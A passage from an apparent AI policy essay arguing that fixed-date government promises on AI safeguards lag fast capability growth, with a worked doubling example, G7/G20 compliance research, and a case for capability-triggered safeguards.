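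Outsiders can seldom see whether a company has kept a promise about its own conduct, whereas household surveys can measure internet use, if imperfectly. This gives companies less reason to keep such promises, because a damaged reputation is often the only penalty for breaking them.

The record on connectivity targets is thus a fair guide to how governments write, monitor and report on AI promises. But its success rates are too low for promises to produce a single report or hold a single meeting, and too high for promises that cost companies money.

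### A fixed date when AI moves faster

Faster technical progress made most connectivity targets easier to meet. As phones became cheaper, half the world's people had one within reach years before the deadline. But faster progress makes a promise to control a technology harder to keep, because the technology arrives sooner and the deadline stays the same.

Suppose governments promise a testing system in two years and expect AI to double in some measure of ability every eight months. They would then be preparing for AI 2³ = 8 times as capable as today's by that measure. If ability doubles every four months instead, AI will reach that level after one year, and a testing system delivered on time will come a year after the AI it was designed for. By then, AI will be 2⁶ = 64 times as capable as today's.

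Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks reliably by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. A safeguard due that December would have come eight months after the systems it was meant for. Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low, so dates based on them will tend to be too late. Fast progress also makes restraint harder, since a company that pauses for three months falls further behind.

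Alarming events can make leaders act. Research on the G20 associates such shocks with better compliance on health and on reform of the international financial institutions. Kirton argues that Anthropic's Mythos model had this effect on the G7 in 2026, because it exposed weaknesses in members' cyber defences. Shorter deadlines are also associated with higher compliance on the G20's climate promises, although this may be because governments set shorter deadlines for easier promises.

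Governments could avoid part of the problem by tying a promise to a capability instead of a date, so that a safeguard has to be ready before any company releases a model with that capability. The companies' frameworks already work this way on paper. For now, though, the company that wants to release a model is usually also the one that tests for the capability and announces that the model has reached it.
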